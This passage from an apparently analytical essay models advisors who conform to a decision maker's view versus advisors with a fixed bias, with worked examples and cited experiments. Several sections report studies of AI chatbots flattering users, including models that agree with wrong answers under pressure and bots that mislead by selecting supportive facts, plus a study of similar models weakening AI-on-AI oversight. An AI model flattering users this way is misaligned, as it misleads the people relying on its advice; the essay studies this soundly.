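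Managers lost less by keeping control than one might expect, because the workers' messages were quite informative. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages mainly in the conflict state. Their messages conveyed more than the simplest equilibria predict, especially when alignment was low. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest share of credulous managers may help explain this. If some managers take messages at face value, even a calculating worker gains by sending informative messages in the states where he and the manager want the same thing.

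The purchasing advisor differs from the workers in the laboratory because his commission makes him want a slightly larger order in every state. The truth never suits him perfectly, so he may not be as honest as they were. Still, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that experiments on signaling typically find talk to be far more informative than standard theory predicts. If the same is true of advisors with a commission, the head would lose less than 12.3 with the strategic advisor when demand has a range of 20, and conformity would start to do harm at a weight below 0.61.

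## The cases in which the principal most needs correcting

The head's average loss per season is 2.25 with an advisor who has λ = 0.3 and no bias left, compared with 4 with the biased advisor. The conforming advisor is better for her on average, but not in every season. His loss is λ²(θ − m)², which exceeds the biased advisor's loss of b² whenever the best order, θ, is more than b/λ away from her guess, m. With b = 2, that distance is about 6.7, so the biased advisor would have served her better whenever the best order is below 3.3 or above 16.7. If demand follows a bell curve, this happens in 18% of seasons.

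| | Her guess is off by less than 6.7 | Her guess is off by more than 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seasons | 82% | 18% |
| Average loss, conforming advisor | 1.05 | 7.64 |
| Average loss, biased advisor | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the conforming advisor's total loss | 38% | 62% |

Even in the bad seasons he is much better than no advisor. When the best order is 20, he reports 17 and she loses 9, whereas she would lose 100 by following her own guess of 10. A flattering advisor can still correct people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that a mildly sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average. But when the best order is 20, she would lose only 4 with the biased advisor.

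She can't pick out these seasons in advance, because if she knew that her guess was 10 too low, she would raise it. Counting how often each advisor comes closer to the truth wouldn't help her either. At λ = 0.4 the two advisors have the same average loss, yet the conforming one is closer in 68% of seasons. At λ = 0.5 he is still closer in 58%, although his average loss has risen to 6.25. For any weight between 0.40 and 0.59, he is closer in most seasons but has the higher average loss.

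When approval only dilutes the bias, the harm still occurs mostly in seasons of weak demand. At λ = 0.3, the diluted report is also worse than the original when demand exceeds 21.3, but demand is that high in only about one season in 85.

### When her largest errors are also the costliest

Squared loss already counts large misses heavily, but it counts a miss of a given size the same in every season, and the actual harm may vary. In a slump the firm is short of cash, so 3,000 unsold coats that would only be a nuisance in a normal year could ruin it. In a boom, customers who find the shelves empty may go to a rival and stay there. The head's guess is also likely to be far off in both slumps and booms.

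Suppose the importance of a season grows with the square of her error, scaled so that the average season has a weight of 1. A season in which she is off by 5 then gets a weight of 1, and one in which she is off by 10 gets a weight of 4. The biased advisor loses 4 every time, so his weighted average is still 4. The conforming advisor loses most in the seasons that count most. His weighted loss is

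λ² × (average of (θ − m)⁴) / σ² = 3λ²σ²

because the average fourth power of a deviation under a bell curve is 3σ⁴. At λ = 0.3 his loss therefore triples from 2.25 to 6.75, and the biased advisor becomes the better choice. The break-even weight falls from 0.40 to 0.23 if approval removes the bias and from 0.28 to 0.10 if it only dilutes it.

Squared weighting is steep, and few firms could say how steep their own should be. If the principal's errors follow a bell curve and importance grows as the size of her error to the power p, the conforming advisor's loss is p + 1 times its unweighted value. When importance is proportional to her error (p = 1), he loses 4.5, which is still more than the biased advisor loses. The conforming advisor does better than the biased one only if p is below about 0.78.

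High stakes don't reverse the ranking if they are unrelated to the size of the principal's error. They can even favour the conforming advisor, since people often prepare more carefully for important decisions. His agreement does less harm to a principal who prepares this way than to one whose biggest decisions surprise her. Suppose half of the seasons matter three times as much as the others, and her guess has a standard error of 3 in the important ones and 6.4 in the rest. The average squared gap is still 25, but weighted by importance it is only 17, and the conforming advisor's loss falls to 1.53.

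### Why average accuracy can hide the problem

If a principal is right 95% of the time, an advisor who always repeats her view is also right 95% of the time, but she learns nothing from him. An advisor who is right only 80% of the time can help her more if his mistakes are independent of hers. In 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, she makes 50 mistakes, and he objects to 40 of them. He also objects to 190 of the 950 decisions she got right. If she reconsiders whenever he objects, and always reaches the right answer when she does, her mistakes fall from 50 to 10, but she has to reconsider 230 decisions.

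The less accurate advisor's independence helps the principal only if she can investigate a disagreement or if some mistakes are worse than others. Otherwise she should ignore him, because she is right in 190 of their 230 disagreements.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't, and their mistakes are independent. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. When both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%. In a million people, both would flag 490 of the 1,000 who are ill and about 100 who are healthy.

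The AI system in this example is right about 99.0% of the time, less than the 99.9% anyone could score by calling everybody healthy. A system that copied the doctor's flags would also be right 99.0% of the time, but its agreement would leave a flagged patient's chance of disease at 6.5%.

Amin and colleagues measure how useful advice is to the doctor by its marginal value, the most it could reduce her expected loss beyond what she could achieve with her own information. With squared loss, this equals the reduction in the remaining variance. Suppose the purchasing advisor doesn't observe demand but, like the head, gets a figure by talking to customers. As before, the head's own figure cuts her loss from 100 to 25.

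- If his figure is as precise as hers and comes from different customers, it can reduce her loss to 14.3.
- If half of his customers are people she has already talked to, it can reduce her loss only to 20.
- If he has talked to exactly the same customers, her loss stays at 25.
- If his figure has three times the error variance of hers but all of his customers are new to her, her loss again falls to 20.

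An advisor with a much rougher figure can therefore help her as much as one who is equally precise but shares half of her evidence. These values assume that she knows about the overlap. Amin and colleagues also study people who don't and so treat shared evidence as independent confirmation. If the head made this mistake with the advisor who talked to the same customers, her loss would rise to 26.5, and she would have done better not to ask him.

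A similar worry applies when one AI model checks another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap after allowing for chance, and found that the mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A newer model may therefore answer more questions correctly but miss more of the mistakes another model is likely to make.

Researchers can measure an advisor's contribution more accurately by scoring only the cases where it could have changed the person's answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with advice from AI systems, reports the share of correct final answers among cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For a conforming system, this measure works only if the researchers record the system's answer before showing it the person's. Otherwise, the system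 may change its answer to match, which hides the initial disagreement.

Instructing a model to agree with the user can sharply reduce its accuracy when the user pushes a wrong answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions, then had a simulated user repeatedly argue against its answers to factual questions. The model was right 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instruction and 8.7% when instructed to agree with the user. If such arguments came up in 5% of conversations, and all three versions were right 90% of the time in the others, their overall scores would be 89.6%, 88.5% and 85.9%. The gap of 73 percentage points in cases where the user needs correcting would shrink to less than 4 in the average.

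### When the bias does more damage

In individual cases, the biased advisor can also do more harm than the conforming one, especially if his bias leads to the more expensive kind of mistake. Suppose a surplus costs five times as much as a shortage of the same size, rather than the same amount. The biased advisor always orders 2 too much, so his loss rises from 4 to 20. The conforming advisor with λ = 0.3 orders too much only when demand is weaker than the head expected, so his average loss rises from 2.25 to 6.75.

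The conforming advisor now also does worse than the biased one in fewer seasons, about 9% instead of 18%. When demand is weak, both advisors order too much, and the conforming one still does worse only if the principal's guess is more than 6.7 too high. When demand is strong, the conforming advisor orders too little, which costs less than ordering too much, so her guess has to be almost 15 too low before he does worse. Even with the squared weights on her largest errors, the two advisors are nearly level, at 20.25 for conformity and 20 for bias. If shortages were the more expensive mistake, the conforming advisor would do worse even without the weights.

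Bias is also the bigger problem in a firm that makes many close decisions. Suppose the head approves a new product whenever the advisor reports a profit above zero. The true profit varies around the head's guess with a standard deviation of 5, and the biased advisor again adds 2. If the guess is zero, the conforming advisor shrinks every figure toward zero but never changes its sign, so the head makes no mistakes. With the biased advisor, the head approves every product that would lose less than 2, which is about 155 out of 1,000, with a combined loss of about 153.

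The order reverses for products she already likes. If she guesses a profit of 10, the conforming advisor lets through about 21 bad products in 1,000, with a combined loss of 30, while the biased one lets through 15, with a loss of 12. In a firm that faces both kinds of product in equal numbers, the commission does several times as much damage as the conformity. The bad products that the conforming advisor lets through lose more on average, but there are too few of them to match the biased advisor's total loss.

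### When a hostile critic is better than a neutral one

An advisor may also go along with a bad decision because objecting would make him look incompetent. In *Partisanship and the Effectiveness of Oversight*, Fox and Van Weelden (2008) show that a critic with a grudge can then serve the public better than a neutral one. In their model, an executive proposes a new policy and an overseer can veto it. Both want the policy that is best for the public, but they care far more about looking competent to the public, which judges them before it learns whether the policy was right.

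A competent politician always receives the right signal about the policy, while an incompetent one receives a signal no better than a coin toss. Neither the executive nor the overseer knows for certain whether they are competent, but the overseer has a private hint about her own ability. Suppose the executive has an 80% chance of being competent, the overseer has a 50% chance, and her hint is right 75% of the time. The public gains 1 if the new policy is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so the overseer should veto it when the chance that it is right is below two-thirds.

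The executive's proposal alone implies a 90% chance that the policy is right. If the overseer's signal disagrees and her hint is favourable, the chance falls to 56% and she should veto. If her hint is unfavourable, the chance is still 84% and she should let the policy through.

A neutral overseer never vetoes in this example. The executive is probably right, so a veto would suggest that the overseer is wrong. It would also suggest that she has a favourable hint about her own competence, since an overseer who doubted herself would have more reason to defer. But the public would still lower its estimate of her competence from 50% to 37.5%, so she approves the policy.

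The veto would hurt the executive more, because his reputation would fall from 80% to 50%. An overseer who gains from his embarrassment may therefore accept the damage to her own reputation, but only if she values a fall in his at least about 42% as much as an equal rise in hers. In that case she vetoes when she has good reason to, although her motive is to harm him.

How well the overseer knows her own ability determines which kind of overseer the public should want. With the same executive and the same policy payoffs, she should veto only when her signal disagrees and her hint is favourable, and only if the hint is accurate enough:

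| Accuracy of her hint | Should she ever veto? | What a neutral overseer does | Best overseer for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.64 | no | never vetoes | neutral is good enough |
| 0.64 to 0.66 | yes | never vetoes | none helps |
| 0.66 to 0.83 | yes | never vetoes | moderately hostile |
| above 0.83 | yes | vetoes too often | friendly |

Let π be the executive's chance of being competent. A neutral overseer approves everything when the accuracy of her hint is below 1/(2 − π). A hostile overseer can do better if the accuracy is also above 1/(2 + π − 2π²), provided vetoes are worthwhile at all. When π is 0.8, these thresholds are about 0.83 and 0.66. At accuracies between 0.64 and 0.66, even an overseer who cared almost as much about hurting the executive as about her own reputation would never veto. Above 0.83, a veto signals so much confidence that it improves the overseer's reputation,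 and overseers with unfavourable hints start vetoing too. The public then does better with an overseer who wants the executive to look good.

The right amount of hostility lies in a narrow range. If the overseer gives the policy outcome a weight of 0.05 and her own reputation a weight of 1, the ideal weight on hurting the executive in the original example is between about 0.37 and 0.50. The range shrinks toward a single point as she cares less about policy. Above it, she sometimes vetoes policies she should let through. If she wants to hurt the executive almost as much as to help herself and cares very little about policy, she vetoes in about 23% of the cases where her signal disagrees but her hint is unfavourable. These vetoes cancel about three-quarters of the benefit of her justified ones, though the public is still slightly better off than with the neutral overseer.

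The hostile overseer's advantage also depends on the public judging the executive and the overseer before it knows for certain whether the policy was right. If the public already knew, a veto could no longer change its opinion of the executive, and a hostile overseer whose own reputation would suffer from a veto would stay silent too. Fox and Van Weelden find that a hostile overseer can still do better than a neutral one when the public learns the truth only imperfectly.

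Private discussion doesn't always solve the problem either. If the executive and the overseer shared their information and chose a policy together, keeping the status quo would reveal that they had disagreed, so they might adopt the new policy to protect both reputations. A direct rival for the executive's job may be no use as an overseer because the rival is too eager to make the executive look bad. Fox and Van Weelden cite a model by Glazer in which, for this reason, the opposition's comments convey nothing useful.

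Unlike an advisor with a commission, the overseer in Fox and Van Weelden's model wants the right policy, and her bias concerns only who looks competent. The model therefore gives the head no reason to tolerate the commission, but it does give her a reason to value an advisor who enjoys proving her wrong. The published version, Fox and Van Weelden (2010), presents the result as a new argument for divided government.

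Buisseret (2013), in *A Political Economy of the Separation of Electoral Origin*, studies the opposite danger, an overseer who rejects good proposals to look discerning. In his model, the overseer knows her own ability exactly, and voters learn whether a policy is good only if she lets it pass. An incompetent overseer can therefore use a veto to hide her ignorance. If voters must keep or dismiss her together with the politician who made the proposal, a veto that hurts his chances also hurts hers, so she vetoes less often. Voters can gain from this even though they have fewer choices. The arrangement works much like the friendly overseer that Fox and Van Weelden recommend when overseers know their own ability well.

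Hostile critics may also make honest ones quieter. In Bussing and Pomirchy's model (*Congressional oversight and electoral accountability*, 2022), partisan legislators always investigate the executive, whether or not wrongdoing is likely. Sincere legislators, who want to correct only real wrongdoing, hold back because an investigation could make them look partisan and cost them re-election. They behave much like Morris's honest advisor, who shades his advice to avoid seeming biased.

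## Whether the principal can undo the distortion

A head who knows how her advisor distorts his figures can correct them before she orders. If he always adds 2, she subtracts 2. If he reports (1 − λ)θ + λm, she can work backward, because she knows her own guess:

θ = (report − λm) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5 and a guess of 10, a report of 15 means that demand is 20. If approval has only diluted the bias, the formula gives θ + b, so she also has to subtract the bias of 2. Both corrections are exact, so she loses no information to a constant bias or a steady pull as long as she knows b and λ and hears exactly the figure the advisor intended. The exception is λ = 1, where he reports 10 whatever demand is, and she can't infer demand from his report.

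Her correction may also change what the advisor says. The advisor with a commission can start adding 4, as in the earlier sections. A conforming advisor who notices that she reads 15 as 20 may say 12.5 next time so that she reads it as 15, which makes her formula out of date. We assume for now that neither advisor reacts.

### Noise that enters after the shading

Reports can be slightly wrong for reasons unrelated to either distortion, for example because the advisor speaks from memory. Suppose this adds a random error with variance η² after he has shaded his figure. To undo a pull of λ = 0.5, the head has to double the distance between the report and her guess, which also doubles the error. In general, the remaining variance is η²/(1 − λ)².

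The principal can subtract a constant bias without magnifying the error. But if the bias varies unpredictably with variance s², she can subtract only its average, which leaves a mean squared error of η² + s².

With η = 1 and λ = 0.5, the principal's loss is 4 with the conforming advisor and 1 + s² with the biased one, so conformity is worse when s² is below 3. If the bias comes from a commission that varies with a standard deviation of 1.5, s² is 2.25, and she would do better with the biased advisor. The threshold for s² is about 1 at λ = 0.3 and 24 at λ = 0.8. Without noise, conformity does no harm if the principal knows how strong it is and the advisor doesn't merely repeat her view, but an unpredictable bias still does some harm.

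Undoing the whole pull isn't always wise. The table shows the principal's average loss with the conforming advisor when η = 1 and her own guess has a standard error of 5.

| λ | Report taken at face value | Pull undone completely | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 3.25 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 7.25 | 4.00 | 3.45 |
| 0.8 | 17.00 | 25.00 | 12.50 |
| 0.9 | 21.25 | 100.00 | 20.00 |

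At λ = 0.8, a complete correction multiplies the difference between the report and the principal's guess by five, and leaves her no better off than with no advice. The best correction is smaller, because a report far from her guess is probably partly due to chance. At λ = 0.5, she should multiply the difference by 1.72 instead of 2, so if her guess is 10 and the report is 15, she should order 18.6. The limits on s² stay the same if she also makes the best use of the biased advisor's reports.

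Rounding does similar damage. If an advisor with λ = 0.9 rounds to whole thousands, he says 10 whenever demand is between 5 and 15, which happens in about two seasons out of three, and 11 whenever it is between 15 and 25. A biased advisor who rounds the same way still lets her work out demand to within half a thousand.

Noise in what the advisor observes doesn't stop the head from undoing the distortion. If his estimate of demand has an error with a standard deviation of 2, conformity shrinks the error along with the information, and the head can reverse the shrinkage and recover exactly the estimate he started with.

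An AI model trained on approval adds random variation of its own. In the idealized training described earlier, a pull of λ = 0.33 reduces the variance of the answers from 1 to 0.67, but undoing the pull raises it to 1.5, higher than it was before training. A user can reduce this to 0.15 by averaging the answers from ten fresh conversations, which wouldn't work with a human advisor because he would remember his first answer.

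### When the strength of the pull is unknown

Suppose the advisor reports 13. Demand is then 14.3 if λ is 0.3, and 20 if λ is 0.7. If he reports 10, demand is 10 for either value of λ. The head's uncertainty about λ therefore matters most when her guess is far from the truth, while uncertainty about a constant bias affects every report equally.

A wrong correction can be worse than none. If she assumes that λ is 0.5 and it is really 0.3, her average loss is 4, compared with 2.25 if she had left the reports alone. If λ is really 0.7, her average loss is also 4, but it would have been 12.25 without the correction.

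Two managers can also read the same report very differently if one suspects strong conformity and the other doesn't. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that people who are uncertain and disagree about the bias in public information can remain divided or move further apart, even though they all update their beliefs rationally.

If the head later learns what demand was, she can estimate λ from her records, because the advisor's reports rise by 1 − λ for every extra thousand of demand. With η = 1, ten seasons of records would usually let her estimate λ to within about 0.13. If she never learns demand, she can't estimate λ from his reports alone, because reports close to her guesses may mean that he conforms or that she guesses well.

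If the advisor is software, she can estimate λ without records. Suppose she tells an AI model that her guess is 10 and gets the answer 14, then says 20 in a new conversation and gets 19. Changing her guess by 10 moved the answer by 5, so λ is 0.5, and either answer then implies that demand is 18. That figure still includes any constant bias, and the method assumes that the model moves the same share of the way toward every guess.

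The principal runs a greater risk when she learns about the advisor's conformity from the same conversation that is supposed to inform her. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a perfectly rational user who wants to know which of two claims is true and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and the bot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. The bot usually reports one of them at random, but at some fixed rate it instead makes whatever statement, true or invented, best supports the opinion she just gave. She starts with no idea of this rate and revises her estimate as she goes.

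A user who suspects the bot of sycophancy learns how often it is sycophantic quite well on average, and she is misled far less often than a user who suspects nothing. But when 10% to 50% of the bot's answers are sycophantic, she still reaches 99% confidence in the false claim more often than with an impartial bot. The risk falls at rates of 60% and above because she soon notices the flattery and discounts it.

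Limiting the bot to true statements doesn't solve the problem, since it can still choose which ones to mention. The restricted bot misled the informed user even more than the bot that could invent evidence did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased selection of facts leaves fewer statistical traces than invented evidence does.

### What agreement and dissent reveal

The head can't undo the distortion from a plain yes or no. If she is right in 70 of 100 cases, the conforming advisor who endorses 60% of her errors agrees with her in those 70 and in 18 of the 30 she gets wrong. His agreement therefore raises her confidence only from 70% to about 80% (70/88). His dissent shows that she is wrong, because he never objects when she is right.

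An independent advisor who is right 80% of the time gives the principal almost the opposite. When he agrees with her, her confidence rises to 90%. But he disagrees in 38% of cases, and in more than a third of those she was right.

Dissent from the conforming advisor remains strong evidence that the principal is wrong, even if he sometimes makes mistakes. His reluctance to contradict her leads him to withhold mistaken objections as well as correct ones. Suppose he wrongly thinks she is mistaken in 5% of the cases where she is right, and also keeps quiet about 60% of these doubts. When he does object, she is still wrong in about 90% of cases.

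The head can't tell which of her advisor's agreements are empty just by looking at them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls agreement genuine if the user's claim is correct and sycophantic if it is not, but the model repeats the claim either way. The paper counts only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer, so that it doesn't count ignorance as sycophancy. The head could use the same check on her advisor only if she could get his answer without giving him hers.

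Asking the advisor to confirm his view doesn't help either. If he endorses the same errors every time, ten agreements leave the principal at 80%, just as one does. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how a user who treats each such agreement as new evidence grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

### Advice from someone with a known leaning

A conforming advisor's dissent is informative because it goes against his inclination, and advice that goes against an advisor's bias can be informative for the same reason. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) shows that a rational decision maker may do well to seek advice slanted toward her own view, even if it is no cheaper and she does not enjoy hearing it.

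*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on this with a model in which the advisor can only say yes or no. Suppose a new product earns the head a profit of 4 + ε, where ε (epsilon) is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10 and only the advisor observes it. Without advice, the head goes ahead with the product and expects to gain 4. Each advisor values the product at *a* + ε and recommends it if that value is positive.

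| Advisor | Says no in | Her average profit if she ignored his no | Expected profit with his advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| enthusiast (a = 8) | 10% of cases | −5 | 4.5 |
| shares her view (a = 4) | 30% | −3 | 4.9 |
| neutral (a = 0) | 50% | −1 | 4.5 |
| opponent (a = −5) | 75% | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The principal ignores the opponent because he says no so readily that a product still looks worthwhile after he rejects it. The best advisor shares her view exactly, and the enthusiast is as useful as the neutral advisor. The enthusiast misses some bad products, but when he says no, the product is terrible.

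*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's idea to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can give a warning that a neutral advisor cannot. In the example, this is true if changing course is costly. If cancelling the product would cost the head 2, she would ignore a no from the neutral advisor but act on one from the enthusiast. The enthusiast would then be as useful as the advisor who shares her view.

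Suppose an advisor shares the head's view but dislikes contradicting her, so he speaks up only when her choice would cost more than 4. When she favours a product, he behaves like the enthusiast, who is keener than she is by 4, and recommends it unless it would lose more than 4. When she expects a product to lose 4, he recommends it only if it would gain more than 4, while the enthusiast still recommends it whenever it would lose less than 4. Each advisor misjudges a fifth of the products, at an average cost of 2, so the known bias and the known reluctance do equal harm here. If profits followed a bell curve, the bias would do more harm, because its mistakes about products she dislikes would fall nearer the average, where more products lie.

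The firmer the head's opinion, the fewer advisors of either kind she can use. If she expected a profit of 8, she could use only advisors whose view of the product was within 2 of hers, compared with 6 in the original example. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, points out that overcoming a strong opinion takes strong contrary evidence, so an advisor who recommends the alternative too readily is of little use. People therefore prefer like-minded advisors, whose simple recommendations tend to reinforce what they already believe. Each choice of advisor can be sensible and still preserve a mistaken opinion, especially if information is costly.

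An advisor who favours the principal's choices is also less useful for convincing others. Letterie and Swank add a parliament that has to approve the project. Suppose the head needs approval from a board that values the same product at ε − 3. If the enthusiast says yes, ε averages 1, so the board expects to lose 2 and refuses. If the neutral advisor says yes, ε averages 5, so the board agrees. The head may therefore choose an advisor whose preferences are closer to the board's than she would if she needed advice only for herself.

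### Whether more advisors help

If several advisors have unrelated biases, averaging their reports removes much of the harm. Suppose their biases average zero and have a variance of 4. Relying on one advisor then gives an average loss of 4, while averaging the reports of four advisors gives an average loss of 1. If two buyers take equal commissions from rival suppliers, their biases might even cancel out, provided one buyer gains from large orders and the other from small ones.

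Averaging reports doesn't remove the effect of a shared commission or a shared pull toward the head's guess. If a commission leads every advisor to add 2, the average report is also 2 too high. Four advisors with λ = 0.5 who all know that the head's guess is 10 give an average loss of 6.25, the same as one advisor, and their agreement may make her more confident. If she knows how strong the pull is, more reports do help her undo it, because the noise averages out. With η = 1, the loss after a complete correction falls from 4 with one advisor to 1 with four.

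The principal can't tell how strongly her advisors conform by comparing their reports. Suppose she expects demand to be 10, one advisor reports 13, and another reports 16. Demand could be 16, with conformity weights of 0.5 and 0, or 20, with weights of 0.7 and 0.4. But if the advisors know demand exactly and have no bias, their reports will lie between her estimate and actual demand. The advisor who disagrees with her most is then closest to the truth, so averaging the reports or following the majority would be a mistake.

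How much the principal can learn from unanimous advice on a yes-or-no decision also depends on whether the advisors endorse the same errors. If three advisors each endorse 60% of her errors independently, their agreement raises her confidence from 70% to 92%. If they all endorse the same errors, their agreement raises it only to 80%, as one advisor's agreement would.

Consulting a second AI system may not undo the distortion, because the second system may conform to the user just as the first did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that leading AI models commonly affirm users, even when that means rejecting something the user explicitly said. For instance, a user who says she did something wrong may be told that she did not.

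Adding advisors may also change what each one says. In the models of political advice, an expert who would be honest as the only advisor may start to lie when the leader also consults an ally. Migrow and colleagues also consider a leader who isn't sure how biased the expert is. As it becomes more likely that his views are as close to hers as the ally's are, she may go from consulting only the expert to consulting both. A new leader might therefore start with the experienced officials she inherited and bring in her own people once she has learned to trust those officials.

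An unbiased second opinion helps people who can't make these corrections themselves. Robertson (2011), in *Biased advice*, found that disclosing an advisor's bias improved laypeople's performance when an unbiased advisor was also available. Having an unbiased advisor affected their performance most, but they judged poorly whether they needed one.

### Withholding the principal's opinion

An advisor can't move toward the head's guess if he doesn't know it. She can keep it to herself until he reports, then combine the two figures, so she loses none of the information in her own guess. Under Prendergast's contract, he will also report honestly if she stays silent, as long as he can't find out her guess some other way.

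A rumour about the principal's opinion can be worse than an open statement of it. Suppose an advisor with λ = 0.5 moves halfway toward a rumour that differs from her guess by about 5 in a random direction. If she takes his report at face value, her average loss is 12.5, twice what it would be if he knew her guess. If she assumes that he moved toward her real guess and fully corrects for that, her loss is 25, no better than with no advice. She can undo the pull only if she knows which number he moved toward. Keeping her opinion to herself also doesn't help if he is pulled toward what everyone in the trade expects.

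de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, give another reason for silence. In their model, a manager who may have information about a project asks a worker to find out more. The project goes ahead only if her final estimate is close enough to the truth, and the worker benefits if it does. He therefore wants her to be accurate and always reports honestly, so what she protects by hiding her information is his effort.

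For example, suppose the best order averages 22 with a standard deviation of 10, and the project succeeds if the head's final estimate is within 3 of demand. The head may have a figure from her customers with an error variance of 33.3. The worker can glance at the sales data, for an error variance of 25, or study them, for one of 4. If the head has no figure, studying instead of glancing raises the chance of success from 50% to 87%, a gain of about 38 percentage points. If she has one, studying raises the chance from 60% to 89%, a gain of 29 points. A worker who thinks studying is worth the trouble only for a gain of at least 33 points will study in the first case and glance in the second.

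Showing him her figure also has an advantage, because it saves him from rediscovering what she knows. If seeing it reduced the trouble of studying by more than about 12%, he would still study. de Bettignies and Zabojnik find that the manager shares her information when it makes his work much easier and hides it when it makes little difference. In between, she sometimes shares it and sometimes hides it.

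Hiding her figure creates a commitment problem for the head. Suppose she has a figure in 60% of seasons and always conceals it. When she is silent, the worker thinks there is a 60% chance that she has one, so he expects studying to add only about 32 points and glances instead. He does this even when she has no figure, which is when his work matters most. If she could commit to sharing her figure a third of the times she has one, the chance that she has one when silent would fall to 50%. Studying would then add just over 33 points, and he would study whenever she was silent.

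Without a binding commitment, she would be tempted to hide her figure whenever she had one, because hiding it that season could only make him work harder. De Bettignies and Zabojnik therefore conclude that managers conceal too much, and that a manager who could commit in advance would share at least as much as one who could not, and often more. Open-book management, in which a firm promises to show employees its operating information, is one practical form of commitment. But a manager who is nearly always informed would not promise to share everything, because she would rarely be wrongly suspected of hiding something.

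They also find that a manager with more precise information shares it less often, as long as the precision doesn't make the worker's search easier, because the worker is more tempted to rely on a precise figure. The worker in this model has no wish to please the manager, so the model doesn't measure how much conformity silence prevents. A head whose advisor wants her approval has reason to keep quiet both to stop him from relying on her information and to stop him from conforming to it. She also has the same difficulty convincing him that she isn't hiding anything.

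### When the advisor makes the correction first

The advisor can also adjust his report for what he expects the principal to do with it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an advisor whose client may also consult an AI system. He can predict the system's advice but doesn't know whether she will consult it. He exaggerates even when he only wants her to get the right answer.

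Suppose demand is 14, the head's guess is 10, and the AI system would repeat her 10. If she doesn't consult it, she averages her guess with the advisor's report, so he should say 18 to make her order 14. If she does consult it, she averages her guess, his report and the AI's answer, so he should say 22. If both cases are equally likely, his best report is about 19.2. She then orders 14.6 without the AI and 13.1 with it, and her average loss is 0.62.

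The loss would be zero if the advisor knew that the principal never consulted the AI system, or that she always did, because he could then exaggerate by exactly the right amount. With these numbers, the loss is greatest when she consults the system 60% of the time. Greater trust in the AI increases the loss, and so does anything in its answer that the advisor can't predict.

All this depends on the head treating 19.2 as the advisor's honest estimate and averaging it with her guess in the usual way. If she trusted him completely, she would order 19.2, which is 5.2 too much. If she suspected him of conforming and tried to undo a pull toward 10, she would order even more. When an advisor and a principal each correct for the other, they can do worse than if only one of them did, even when both want the right answer.

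Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of such advice with 69 participants in an online forecasting game. They placed one recommendation as far from the true answer as the other, but on the opposite side, so that the average of the two was exactly right. The average error of the final forecasts was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The difference is too imprecise to show that the adjustment helped, since the 95% interval runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5. The researchers set the recommendations using the true answers, which a real advisor may not know.

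In earlier rounds that displayed two AI recommendations, the weights fitted to participants' forecasts were about 35% on their own first guess, 37% on one recommendation and 28% on the other. Errors in the first guess therefore still affected the forecasts even when the recommendations cancelled out.

Participants also differed in how often they obtained the second recommendation when they had to type a code to see it. In ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 never did and three always did. An advisor who could tell these people apart would know better how far to exaggerate for each, but he can't tailor his exaggeration if he gives everyone the same recommendation.

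## Experiments with agreeable AI advisors

Whether a particular advisor's conformity is worse than his bias depends on how far he moves toward the principal's view (λ), how wrong her view tends to be (G), how much weight she gives his advice (w) and how biased he was to begin with (b). These values can't be derived algebraically, but recent experiments with AI systems give rough information about λ and w, less about G, and almost none about b.

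### People who talked to a chatbot before deciding

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten tasks, drawn at random from 30 that economists often study. The tasks included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings, working out a tax bill and deciding how much to give a stranger. In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone in a third of cases, and in the rest they decided after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version imitated an ordinary consumer chatbot, and the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

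The table shows the results in standard deviations, except in the first row. The gap is the average difference between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
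| Change in error, tasks with a correct answer | – | −0.12 | −0.04 to −0.10 |
| Change in certainty, tasks with a correct answer | – | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Change in certainty, other tasks | – | +0.12 | +0.19 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, but it still narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22. Both groups moved toward the middle by about the same amount. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from the gap with no chatbot.

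Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, few of whom expected this result. Most (82%) predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring people closer together and that its sycophancy would weaken this effect.

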